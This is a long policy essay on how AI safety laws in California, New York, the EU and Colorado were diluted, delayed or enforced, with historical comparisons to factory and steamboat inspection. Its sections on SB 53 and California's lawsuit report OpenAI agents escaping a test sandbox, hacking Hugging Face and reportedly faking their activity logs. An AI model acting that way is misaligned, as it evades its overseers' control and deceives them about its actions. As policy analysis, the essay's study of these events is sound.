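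Anthropic kept its two limits even though this hurt the company, but in the same week it dropped its general promise to pause training. A company can therefore defend one safety rule against a powerful customer while giving up another under pressure from competitors. The government had a replacement supplier almost immediately, so Anthropic's refusal kept its own models from those uses but did not restrict how the Pentagon used another company's models.

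Yet Anthropic's chief executive signed the Accord with Trump seven months later. By then the government was the company's opponent in court, its partner in a safety agreement and a potential customer. Officials in that position may want developers to tighten controls on their models in general but loosen them for the state.

### What a later government can do with the machinery

Even a well-designed system of oversight can help a later government with different aims. Peterson makes this argument about governments that use AI for administrative decisions, such as who receives a benefit or which firms to investigate. To make these decisions defensible, officials write standard criteria, keep records and require each proposed action to pass a review. A later leader who wants to punish opponents can submit a plan, learn why it was rejected, and revise it until it passes.

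His model separates open lawbreaking from abuse that follows the procedures. Standard rules make open lawbreaking easier to detect, but they also make the review more predictable and therefore easier to exploit. If q is the chance that open abuse succeeds and w the chance that abuse within the rules succeeds, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − q)(1 − w)

In a simplified version of Peterson's model, w = 1 − e^(−hxs), where x is the share of decisions that go through the system, s is how standardised the review is, and h is how easily insiders can exploit it. The numbers below are invented, with x = 1 and h = 0.5, and are based on the assumption that the first steps towards standard rules do the most to prevent open abuse.

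| Standardisation (s) | Open abuse succeeds (q) | Abuse within the rules succeeds (w) | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 22% | 38% |
| 1 | 10% | 39% | 45% |

Some standardisation makes the country much safer, but it becomes less safe again if standardisation is complete. Better safeguards that halve h would reduce the total risk under full standardisation from 45 to 30 percent. Peterson suggests limiting how many versions of a plan officials can submit, having different people review plans and carry them out, and giving courts or other bodies the means to reverse abuses quickly.

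Peterson has no data on the size of these effects, and clearer rules could leave fewer grey areas to exploit. He also finds that a later, well-meaning government may repair only part of the system because public services have come to depend on it.

The model does not cover safety rules for developers, but a similar problem could arise with them. The June 2026 scheme gives the government early access to the models that are best at hacking. The Congressional Research Service says agencies could examine these models for offensive and defensive uses. The NSA, which decides what models the scheme covers, has an interest in both. Three days after signing the order, Trump told national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. A government could use the same early access to warn hospitals about a weakness in their software or to exploit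 that weakness before anyone repairs it. Peterson's second safeguard would mean giving the tests to an agency that does no hacking.

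## Safety statutes: dilution, delay, override and enforcement

Statutes should be the hardest AI safety rules to remove because only a legislature can repeal them, but opponents of AI laws have rarely needed a repeal. They have persuaded legislators to narrow a bill, postpone its start date or replace it before anyone had to comply, and they have asked the federal government to override state laws. The remaining laws still needed officials willing to enforce them.

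### What California dropped

In 2024 the California Legislature passed *SB 1047*, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have given the state some control over which models a company could release. It would have barred a developer from releasing a large model, or using it for anything except training and reasonable evaluation, if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties.

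Wiener made concessions before the final vote. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* describes an amendment, requested by Anthropic, that stopped the attorney general from suing over careless practices until a critical harm had happened or was imminent. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that eight of California's members of Congress still wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom calling the bill's concerns "hypothetical". Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

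When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, he argued that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be dangerous too. But the replacement he signed a year later, SB 53, also covers only models above a computing threshold, and its heavier duties apply only to companies with large revenues. The two bills differ mostly in what they require of the same few companies.

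| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, signed 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unreasonably dangerous model | No release, and no use beyond training and evaluation | No ban |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |
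| New state body | Board of Frontier Models | None; reports go to the existing emergency office |

SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $30 million for a first violation and $90 million for a later one if the model was trained with $300 million of computing.

The cuts continued as SB 53 went through the legislature. An earlier version applied to developers with revenue above $100 million and called for them to disclose whether they could still shut a model down, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The final law raised the threshold to $500 million and dropped that disclosure. According to a later Assembly analysis, legislators also limited most reportable incidents to those that caused actual harm and exempted false statements made in good faith. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million (California Assembly, 2025).

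Whistleblower protections shrank as well. Supporters had wanted broad, standard coverage, but the final text protects only certain employees who report certain catastrophic dangers. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about the harm from insiders revealing proprietary information (*California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*). *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) also attributes the bill's weakening to industry lobbying.

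Wiener's defence is that a bill does nothing unless the governor signs it. In July 2026 he told KQED (*How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*) that he still considered SB 53 strong. It passed the Assembly by 45 votes to 7, and it made legally binding what companies had previously only promised. According to thezvi's *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the vetoed bill mostly required a company to have a safety policy, publish it and follow it. SB 53 kept that requirement but removed the provisions that let someone outside the company judge whether the policy was good enough.

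### Europe's postponed deadlines

The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024, with its requirements scheduled to start in stages. Developers of general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, must document them, and developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. Companies that make or use AI for purposes the Act calls high-risk, such as hiring or lending decisions, must meet standards for accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight.

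An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems. It took effect in July 2026, days before most of those duties were due to start.

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and lending | August 2026 | December 2027 |
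| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The European Commission had a reasonable case for the delay it proposed. Companies were supposed to follow detailed technical standards that the standards bodies had not finished writing. Without them, manufacturers trying to comply would have had to guess what a regulator would later accept.

But some effects of the delay will outlast it. The Act largely exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers significantly change the design. A hiring system first sold in early 2027 would have had to comply under the old timetable, but under the new one its maker can keep selling the same design for years without complying. The delay also gives companies a reason to put off spending on the next deadline, in case the EU moves that one too.

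The main dates for frontier developers' duties did not change. Some developers probably had less to gain from a delay because they had already published safety frameworks that covered much of what the duties required. Delay was also harder to justify because the duties had been in force for almost a year when the Omnibus took effect, so postponing them would have meant withdrawing rules that companies were already supposed to follow.

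### Colorado's law, replaced before it began

Colorado passed the first broad American law on high-risk AI in May 2024. It required developers, and the businesses using their systems, to take reasonable care that AI did not discriminate unlawfully in decisions about things such as jobs, loans and housing. It is the clearest case of a legislature losing confidence in an AI law before it took effect, although the law did not address catastrophic risk.

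The law was due to take effect in February 2026, but legislators postponed it to the end of June. According to Simpson, in *xAI v. Bonta*, Elon Musk's company xAI asked a court on 9 April to stop the state from enforcing the law, arguing that it was unconstitutional. The legislature replaced the law in May.

The lawsuit may have hurried the legislators, but they had been arguing about a rewrite ever since the governor signed the original law with public reservations. The postponement mattered more than it seemed to at the time, because by May 2026 nobody had yet gained anything from the law and few people had a reason to defend it. If it had started in February, some businesses would have finished the required assessments by May, and people refused a loan might have begun to use their new rights. Instead, the businesses that prepared early had spent money for nothing, which gives businesses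 a reason not to prepare early for the next law.

### Washington against the states

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws, which is called preemption. The United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law, so preempting state AI laws without a federal replacement would leave no rule in place.

Congress came close to overriding state AI laws in 2025. A budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, which the Senate version tied to federal money for broadband. On 1 July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Republicans and Democrats had different reasons. Some wanted to protect children or musicians, and others objected on principle to the federal government overruling states. The vote therefore shows that a broad ban on state AI laws was unpopular, but not that 99 senators supported safety rules for frontier models.

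President Trump then tried to get a similar result without Congress. His December 2025 order against state AI laws, Executive Order 14365, called for a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and told the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered most burdensome. It also threatened to withhold some of those states' broadband money. The order cannot cancel a state law by itself. A court has to find that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute, and there was no federal statute on frontier safety.

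The White House has also pressured state legislators directly. In early 2026 it sent a letter opposing Utah's HB 286, a Republican legislator's bill that would have required large developers to publish safety and child protection plans. The letter had no legal force, but legislators from the president's party may need his support at the next election. Such pressure works best before a bill passes, when nobody has to go to court to block it.

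By late 2026, the debate in Congress had moved from whether to have a federal law to what it should leave to the states. The main example is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), and a November 2026 proposal would let stronger state laws stand. A federal ceiling would block stricter state rules, while a federal floor would allow them. Suppose Congress required developers to report serious incidents within 30 days. With a ceiling, California could no longer enforce its 15-day deadline, so the federal law would weaken safety requirements there. With a floor, California would keep its 15-day deadline, and a state with no rule would gain a 30-day one.

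Developers fairly object that a floor could leave them facing fifty different sets of definitions and forms, though this objection is weaker where states copy each other. Lawmakers can also reduce the paperwork without reducing the duty. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that the law lets California's emergency office accept reports made under a federal standard in place of its own, but only if that standard is at least substantially equivalent.

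### Money in elections

AI developers and their investors have also tried to influence who writes the laws. In August 2025, a group called Leading the Future announced that it had more than $100 million to spend on elections. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group wanted a single national policy instead of separate state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had written his state's AI safety bill.

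By contrast, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI regulation. Wiener, who wrote a state AI law and was also running for Congress, received hundreds of thousands of dollars in support from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Mission Local. OpenAI's president was meanwhile funding efforts to elect opponents of such laws.

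This split is the main difference from the model of captured democracy, in which a united elite spends enough to cancel any reform. When companies and individuals disagree, their spending can partly offset each other's. The money may still favour lighter rules, because a legislator who has watched a colleague become a target can safely avoid the subject. The effect would show up in bills that were never introduced or that their sponsors had already softened, and not in election results.

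### What SB 53 requires and what breaking it costs

SB 53, formally the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must follow their published safety frameworks and publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it. The law mainly addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

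The law also covers models that companies use only internally. Developers must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The summaries are not published and are exempt from state public records law. Incident reports are also exempt, and the public sees them only in an anonymised annual overview.

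The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. In September 2026 Anthropic's annualized revenue was roughly $35 billion, or $1 million about every 15 minutes. In the earlier game between two developers, a penalty changed the outcome only if it was larger than the gain from releasing first. The penalty here is almost certainly smaller than that gain, unless a court counts many violations. The publicity from a lawsuit might hurt a developer more than the penalty.

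Detecting violations is a bigger problem. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by ARI, an advocacy group for AI regulation, points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Mission Local reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

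*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), is more hopeful. It treats SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for better laws. It argues that because companies know most about the technology, the state should let them design their precautions, make them disclose the reasons, and then check. The report also accepts that California still has to build much of its ability to check. That may be hard, as the contributors' own careers show. By the time the report came out, one writer had joined the state's emergency office, but another had joined Anthropic and an adviser had joined OpenAI.

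The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as having "High" hacking ability. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI's framework required models at that level to have safeguards against acting against their developer's wishes, and OpenAI had not put them in place.

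OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if a model combined strong hacking ability with the ability to work independently for long periods, and it did not think this model had both. Fortune reported that OpenAI also conceded the wording was unclear. The Midas Project accused the company again in September 2026.

The February dispute exposes a weakness in any law that enforces a company's own promises. OpenAI wrote the rule, applied it, and then explained what it had meant. Courts often read an ambiguous contract clause against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 does not require them to read safety frameworks that way. SB 53 also gives developers a reason to make their next frameworks vaguer. Eight weeks after it took effect, Anthropic moved many of its promises into a list of non-binding goals. Anthropic gave other reasons,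 and there is no evidence that the law prompted the change, but a developer that wanted to reduce its legal exposure would have done much the same.

### Why the July hack fell outside the law

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, SB 53 had been in force for less than seven months. It requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", and a loss of control over a frontier model seems an obvious example. But Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, told legislators on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold".

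Three of the definition's four parts require harm that has already happened: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. The hack injured nobody, and no one has suggested it did $1 billion of damage. The fourth part covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It excludes deception during an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour.

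KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but that reading can be challenged. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, and the agents reportedly faked parts of their own activity logs. A state official who wanted a report could have argued that the test was never meant to produce this deception. The official would still have needed to show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The emergency office did not make this argument, and a spokesperson said the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

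Legislators created part of the gap deliberately when they limited most of the definition to actual harm in the last round of amendments. A near miss therefore usually does not count. This makes the definition poorly suited to learning about catastrophic risks, because the most useful warnings come from incidents that stop short of catastrophe.

Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. The bill's definition of a safety incident did include a model acting without a user's request and a failure of technical controls, but only if the event demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. OpenAI could have disputed that too. The ban on dangerous use would have helped less, because it exempted training and reasonable evaluation, and OpenAI was evaluating its models when they escaped. The annual audits might have helped most, since an auditor could have inspected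 the test environment before July.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* calls it the first suit by a state over the AI cyberattacks. Bonta had opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

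California has not based its first major AI safety case on SB 53, its AI safety law. The first page of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* instead cites the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a much older provision on public nuisances. The complaint's introduction does not mention SB 53 either. SB 53 could still play a part in the case, because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state treat a violation of another statute as an unlawful practice.

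The complaint alleges, among other things, that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. This closely resembles a violation of SB 53, the new statute that punishes large developers for breaking their published frameworks. Bonta instead uses the company's safety assurances as evidence that it misled the public.

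The older laws offer him more remedies than SB 53, which provides for penalties. This suit also asks for court orders to change how OpenAI develops and tests its models, and for the company to give up profits from the alleged misconduct. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. With two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, 200 violations would add up to the $1 million that SB 53 allows for a single violation.

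A public nuisance is something that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the danger from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. The state's courts have extended the idea before, as in 2017, when an appeals court held paint companies responsible for promoting lead paint they knew to be dangerous. But that paint was already in people's homes, while the state is now asking a court to act largely on the risk of future escapes. OpenAI can also say that it has since changed its testing.

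The investigation has already obtained, by subpoena, information that SB 53's reporting system did not produce. The complaint alleges that OpenAI reported to Bonta's staff more than 80 cases in which its agents escaped its control during tests. IBTimes UK notes that these are the company's own reports of lost control, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

California's complaint says OpenAI answered a subpoena with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigations. OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem, had published technical and independent reports, and would keep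 working with Bonta's office. He also said the suit appeared to single OpenAI out over something every major laboratory had found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on these claims.

Bonta sued OpenAI, a company important to California's finances. The state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. A governor who has to balance that budget has a strong reason not to drive the companies away. Voters elect the attorney general separately, so the governor cannot dismiss him for bringing the case. That may be part of why the state's most forceful action came from the attorney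 general's office, while the emergency office, which is under the governor, concluded that the law did not apply.

### Federal and European investigations

The Federal Trade Commission is investigating AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Its power over deceptive claims doesn't depend on any AI statute, so no state veto or lobbying campaign has narrowed it. But the agency usually cannot fine a company for a first deception and must instead obtain an order or a settlement, then seek penalties if the company breaks it. The president, who wants AI companies to police themselves, also appoints the commissioners.

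The European Commission has stronger powers on paper. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself, order a developer to reduce a serious risk and, as a last resort, restrict a model or remove it from the European market. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

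The Commission has started with requests for information, the mildest of its powers. A developer can be fined just for giving incorrect answers, and the answers can justify a closer inspection. It is much less certain that Europe will go as far as restricting an American model, because European businesses would lose a tool they use and the US government objects to foreign rules that burden its companies.

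### Where the laws became stricter

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It wanted the law to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also wanted better protection throughout development against models that circumvent a company's own controls.

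Engadget describes OpenAI's new position on SB 53 as a reversal, saying the company opposed the bill in 2024. OpenAI actually opposed SB 1047 that year, before SB 53 existed. In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI asked for state rules to match federal and international ones and warned about the cost of fragmented regulation, but did not mention SB 53 by name. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* therefore calls the new position a change of emphasis.

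It was still a real change, and it also suited OpenAI. After the July hack, the company had started paying for the kind of monitoring it now wanted the law to require, so a legal duty would add little to its own costs and would make competitors pay too. OpenAI did not ask for outside audits or a ban on releasing dangerous models. A company that has already paid for a precaution can become a useful supporter of a law that requires it, but its support will probably not extend to precautions it hasn't taken.

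New York's RAISE Act, written by Bores, lost some of its force before it was signed but also gained some. The version that passed the legislature in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, with penalties of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's SB 53. The changes removed the ban and set maximum penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The final version kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, much shorter than California's, and created an office to oversee developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

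Illinois followed with SB 315. According to Ziosi and colleagues, SB 53 inspired the frameworks of two states, New York and Illinois. Each new state makes the rules harder to remove, because a developer's lobbyists now have to win in three state capitals or once in Congress. But copying can also spread mistakes. A state that adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident will also adopt the gap that let the July hack go unreported.

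Wiener, Bores and Daniel Didech, who wrote the Illinois law, did not think their statutes were enough. In September 2026 they called on AI companies to agree on a safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*. They wanted developers to slow down, but none of the three statutes gave a state the power to order that.

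## Government inspectors in British factories and on American steamboats

The first safety laws for factories and steamboats, like California's first AI safety law, provided no reliable way to check whether companies complied. Britain and the United States later changed who inspected them, and the laws began to work better. Mill and steamboat owners kept their property and ran their businesses throughout.

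### When local magistrates enforced the law

In 1802 the British Parliament limited apprentices in textile mills to 12 hours of work a day and banned them from working at night. In 1819 it barred children under nine from cotton mills and set a 12-hour daily limit for those aged 9 to 16. According to The Peel Web's *Factory Legislation 1802-1878*, Parliament left enforcement of both Acts to unpaid local magistrates called justices of the peace.

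The 1802 Act required magistrates to appoint two visitors each year who had no connection with any mill in the county and could enter mills whenever they liked. But Innes reports in *Origins of the Factory Acts* that by 1819 magistrates were appointing fewer visitors, and those who remained rarely sent in reports. Owners increasingly failed to register their mills, though Sir Robert Peel, who had promoted the Act, was one of the few who still did.

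The Act did help later campaigners, who could argue that Parliament had already accepted the principle of regulating factories.

### Four inspectors with salaries

The UK Parliament's *Factories Act 1833* says that owners had evaded earlier laws partly because no officer had the specific job of enforcing them. The Act created four inspectors for the whole United Kingdom. They could enter any working mill by day or night, question people under oath, make binding rules and try offenders themselves. They had to report to a government minister twice a year. They enforced a 12-hour limit on the working day for people under 18 and a nine-hour limit, which Parliament phased in, for children under 13.

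The inspectors covered about 3,000 mills, according to the Health and Safety Executive, their modern successor. The Act let their assistants enter a mill's office or schoolroom but not its manufacturing rooms. Fines ranged from £1 to £20, and a court could impose only one a day for each kind of offence, however many children the owner had overworked.

The inspectors seemed unlikely to challenge anyone. Ministers gave the jobs to men with political connections, according to *Corruption and the Public Service Ethos in Mid-Victorian Administration* (Cawood, 2020). One of them, Leonard Horner, a geologist and a mill owner's son, thought in 1833 that interfering with the mills of Gloucestershire "would be sure to do harm". The inspectors earned £1,000 a year but paid their own travel costs, and they often stayed with the owners whose mills they inspected.

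Horner changed his mind after he moved to Lancashire in 1836 and saw worse conditions. In his first five weeks there he inspected 596 mills, and he began prosecutions against 114 owners.

Horner took these cases to local magistrates, many of whom were manufacturers. In 1837 the owners of Ashworth's, a cotton firm, sat alongside the magistrates during their own trial in Bolton. The magistrates dismissed three charges and imposed the minimum fine of £1 on each of the other three. Three years later Horner produced a letter in which Henry Ashworth admitted employing a child illegally. The magistrates acquitted the firm because, they said, it had not been wilfully or grossly negligent, and fined the child's father £1.

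Horner had no power to remove these magistrates, but he wrote about them in his reports. The government published the inspectors' reports, newspapers reprinted them, and members of Parliament quoted them in debates. In 1836 manufacturers persuaded the government to introduce a bill to replace the 1833 Act. *The Times* attacked the bill as a threat to children, and ministers dropped it after it passed an early vote with a majority of only two. A parliamentary committee in 1840 criticised the Lancashire magistrates and recommended that mill owners stop hearing factory cases.

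Workers also helped the inspectors. An inspection of a mill at Earby in 1849 found nothing wrong, but an anonymous tip then led Horner's assistant to under-age children whom the owners had hidden in the latrines. Inspectors could not reliably find such cases through visits alone, because news of their arrival spread quickly.

Horner took years to find honest assistants. One took money from mill owners, and another appeared to be keeping fines. In 1837 Horner forbade his staff to accept any share of a penalty, and in 1844 he persuaded the government to pay their travel costs. The inspectors later gained government pensions for themselves and their assistants. Cawood considers these payments essential because badly paid officials had more reason to take bribes.

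### The Ten Hours Act and the relay system

The Factory Act of 1844, which Horner drafted, extended the 12-hour limit to women and required owners to fence dangerous machinery. It also took away the inspectors' power to try cases, so they no longer judged their own prosecutions but depended more on magistrates. In 1847 Parliament cut the limit to ten hours for women and for workers aged 13 to 18.

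Some owners responded with relays, sending people in and out of the mill during a much longer day. A woman might work ten hours spread over fifteen, from 5.30 to 9.30 in the morning, from noon to 3, and from 5.30 to 8.30 in the evening. An inspector who found her at a loom at eight in the evening could not tell whether she had already worked too long unless he had watched her all day. Because some women and young people were always at work, the owner could also keep the men, whose hours the law did not limit, at their machines for most of the fifteen hours.

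The inspectors disagreed about relays. Horner prosecuted owners who used them, while James Stuart, the inspector for Scotland, defended the practice and generally preferred warnings to prosecutions. In August 1849 a Home Office official told Horner that the Home Secretary, Sir George Grey, thought such prosecutions inadvisable. Horner asked whether he should stop, and Grey answered that he did not intend to interfere with inspectors' discretion. Horner had already complained in June that magistrates had supported him in only one of seven prosecutions.

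In 1850 the Court of Exchequer ruled that the law was worded too weakly to ban relays, according to *Factory bill*, an online history of the Factory Acts. The Ten Hours Act was still in force, but owners could now legally defeat its purpose.

Parliament settled the matter later that year with a compromise. Women and young people could work only between 6 in the morning and 6 in the evening, or between 7 and 7, with an hour and a half for meals, and they had to stop at 2 on Saturdays. This raised their maximum week from 58 hours to 60, but an inspector who saw a woman at work at 8 in the evening now knew at once that the owner was breaking the law. Children under 13 did not get the same protection until 1853, when Horner drafted another Act at the request of Lord Palmerston, the new Home Secretary.

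### The owners organise

In March 1855 a group of factory owners met to form an association to oppose the inspectors' methods. They chose Henry Ashworth, whose firm Horner had twice prosecuted, as president, and called the way Horner conducted prosecutions "highly disgraceful". In November they asked Grey, who was again Home Secretary, to remove Horner.

Grey refused, although he had reprimanded Horner for provoking the owners. The law offered Horner little protection, since inspectors served only as long as the Crown wished. A year earlier the government had forced out Edwin Chadwick, a leading public health official, after complaints from engineers and doctors. Cawood cannot say exactly why Horner kept his post, but suggests that Palmerston, by then prime minister, valued Horner's work and sympathised with factory workers.

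The owners could not get rid of the inspectors, but they got the law narrowed. They particularly objected to the inspectors' demand that they fence overhead shafts, which could catch a worker's clothing and drag him into the machinery. In 1856 Parliament required fencing only where women, children and young people were likely to touch the shafts, so men who climbed up to oil them lost the protection.

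### Did the prosecutions work?

A. E. Peacock argued in 1984 that inspectors prosecuted factory owners successfully between 1833 and 1855, contrary to the older view that friendly magistrates protected the owners. Bartrip replied in *Success or failure?* (1985), and Nardinelli in *The Successful Prosecution of the Factory Acts* (1985). Peacock then asked in *Factory Act Prosecutions* (1985) whether the two sides had a hidden consensus. Historians still disagree about how impartially the courts applied the Factory Acts.

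Conviction rates alone cannot show how tough the courts were, because inspectors chose which cases to bring. Suppose an inspector finds 100 offences, 40 with strong evidence and 60 with weak evidence, and the local magistrates convict in 90 percent of strong cases and 20 percent of weak ones. If he prosecutes them all, he wins 48 of the 100 cases. If he learns to bring only the strong cases, he wins 36 of 40, or 90 percent. The courts then look much tougher, although the magistrates are the same and convict fewer owners.

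The kind of punishment matters too. An early list of prosecutions kept by The National Archives includes William Kirk of Burnley, who had employed two young people without medical certificates. The inspector withdrew one of the summonses on payment of costs, "in consideration of the state of trade". A summons withdrawn this way would not appear in a count of convictions. Kirk had also broken the rule at a time when it was costly to obey.

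By 1894 the courts were dismissing only about 2 percent of factory cases (75 of 3,220), according to the Home Secretary's figures in Hansard. Horner had reported only one success in seven, but he was describing the worst period of the dispute over relays, and inspectors may also have become better at choosing cases.

In the 1970s the sociologist W. G. Carson argued that so many respectable owners broke the Factory Acts that inspectors could not treat them all as criminals. In his account, inspectors prosecuted only wilful or persistent offenders and used persuasion with the rest, so breaking the law became a normal part of running a factory. Peter Bartrip and P. T. Fenn challenged this account in 1980. Inspectors did have a practical reason to begin with a warning, because each covered hundreds of mills.

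A warning can protect a child as well as a fine does if the owner expects to be prosecuted for ignoring it. Without that expectation, the law loses its effect even though it hasn't changed. Cawood gives an extreme example from coal mining, where an inspector in Lancashire announced in 1866 that he would enforce a ban on child labour dating from 1842 only if a child was killed.

### Steamboat inspectors whom the owners paid

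In the early nineteenth century, steamboats carried passengers and goods along the Mississippi, the Ohio and other western American rivers, and their high-pressure boilers sometimes exploded. Alabama began requiring inspections in 1826 and several other states followed, but their laws applied only to journeys within one state and had almost no effect, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*.

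In April 1838 the boilers of the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. That July the U.S. Congress passed an act requiring steamboat owners to have their boilers inspected every six months. A federal judge appointed inspectors when an owner applied for an inspection, and the owner paid each inspector $5, much as an AI developer pays its own auditor under the White House Accord. The inspector had to state whether, in his opinion, the boilers were "sound and fit for use", but the act did not define that phrase or require any particular test.

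Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, note that inspectors earned nothing from the system except the fee. Inspections were often careless and sometimes fraudulent. Even an honest inspector could learn little from looking at a boiler without testing it under pressure.

Congress had also tried to deter negligence through the courts. Boat crews could go to prison for up to ten years if their negligence killed someone, and courts had to presume that an explosion resulted from negligence unless the owner proved otherwise. But few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to pay damages.

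### The Act of 1852

In August 1852 the U.S. Congress replaced this system for passenger boats. A customs officer, a federal judge and a supervising inspector now jointly chose two inspectors for each major port, subject to the Treasury's approval. There were nine supervising inspectors (Stein 1992, *Steamboat Regulatory Documents*). The government paid the inspectors, who could also license engineers and pilots.

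Congress replaced the inspector's opinion with a test. Once a year he had to fill each boiler with cold water and raise the pressure to one and a half times the working limit. A weak boiler would leak or split, but less violently than in a steam explosion. A standard new high-pressure boiler had a limit of 110 pounds per square inch, so it had to withstand 165. The inspector could also have a safety valve locked so the crew could not hold it shut to gain speed.

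Steamboat owners on the east coast tended to oppose the change, but many on the western rivers wanted the government to take over inspection and its cost. Owners also wanted engineers to be licensed, perhaps because this would stop competitors from saving money by hiring unqualified ones. In return for owners accepting stronger inspection, Congress dropped the legal presumption that an explosion proved negligence.

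### How much safer steamboats became

In *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966), the historian John G. Burke presented steamboat regulation as a victory of public outcry and scientific knowledge over the belief that owners' self-interest would keep passengers safe. Langlois and colleagues tested part of this story by comparing explosions on the western rivers with the distance passengers and crew travelled. The averages below come from their yearly rates and leave out 1838 and 1852, the years the law changed.

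| Period | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–1837, before federal inspection | 35 | 272 |
| 1839–1851, under the 1838 Act | 9.4 | 86 |
| 1853–1860, under the 1852 Act | 2.3 | 28 |

On these averages, explosions fell by about three-quarters after each Act, but the rate was already falling before 1838. Langlois and colleagues estimated this downward trend, allowed for the age and crowding of the boats, and looked for an extra fall after each Act. They found none after 1838 but a clear one after 1852, with about 65 percent fewer explosions than the trend alone would have produced.

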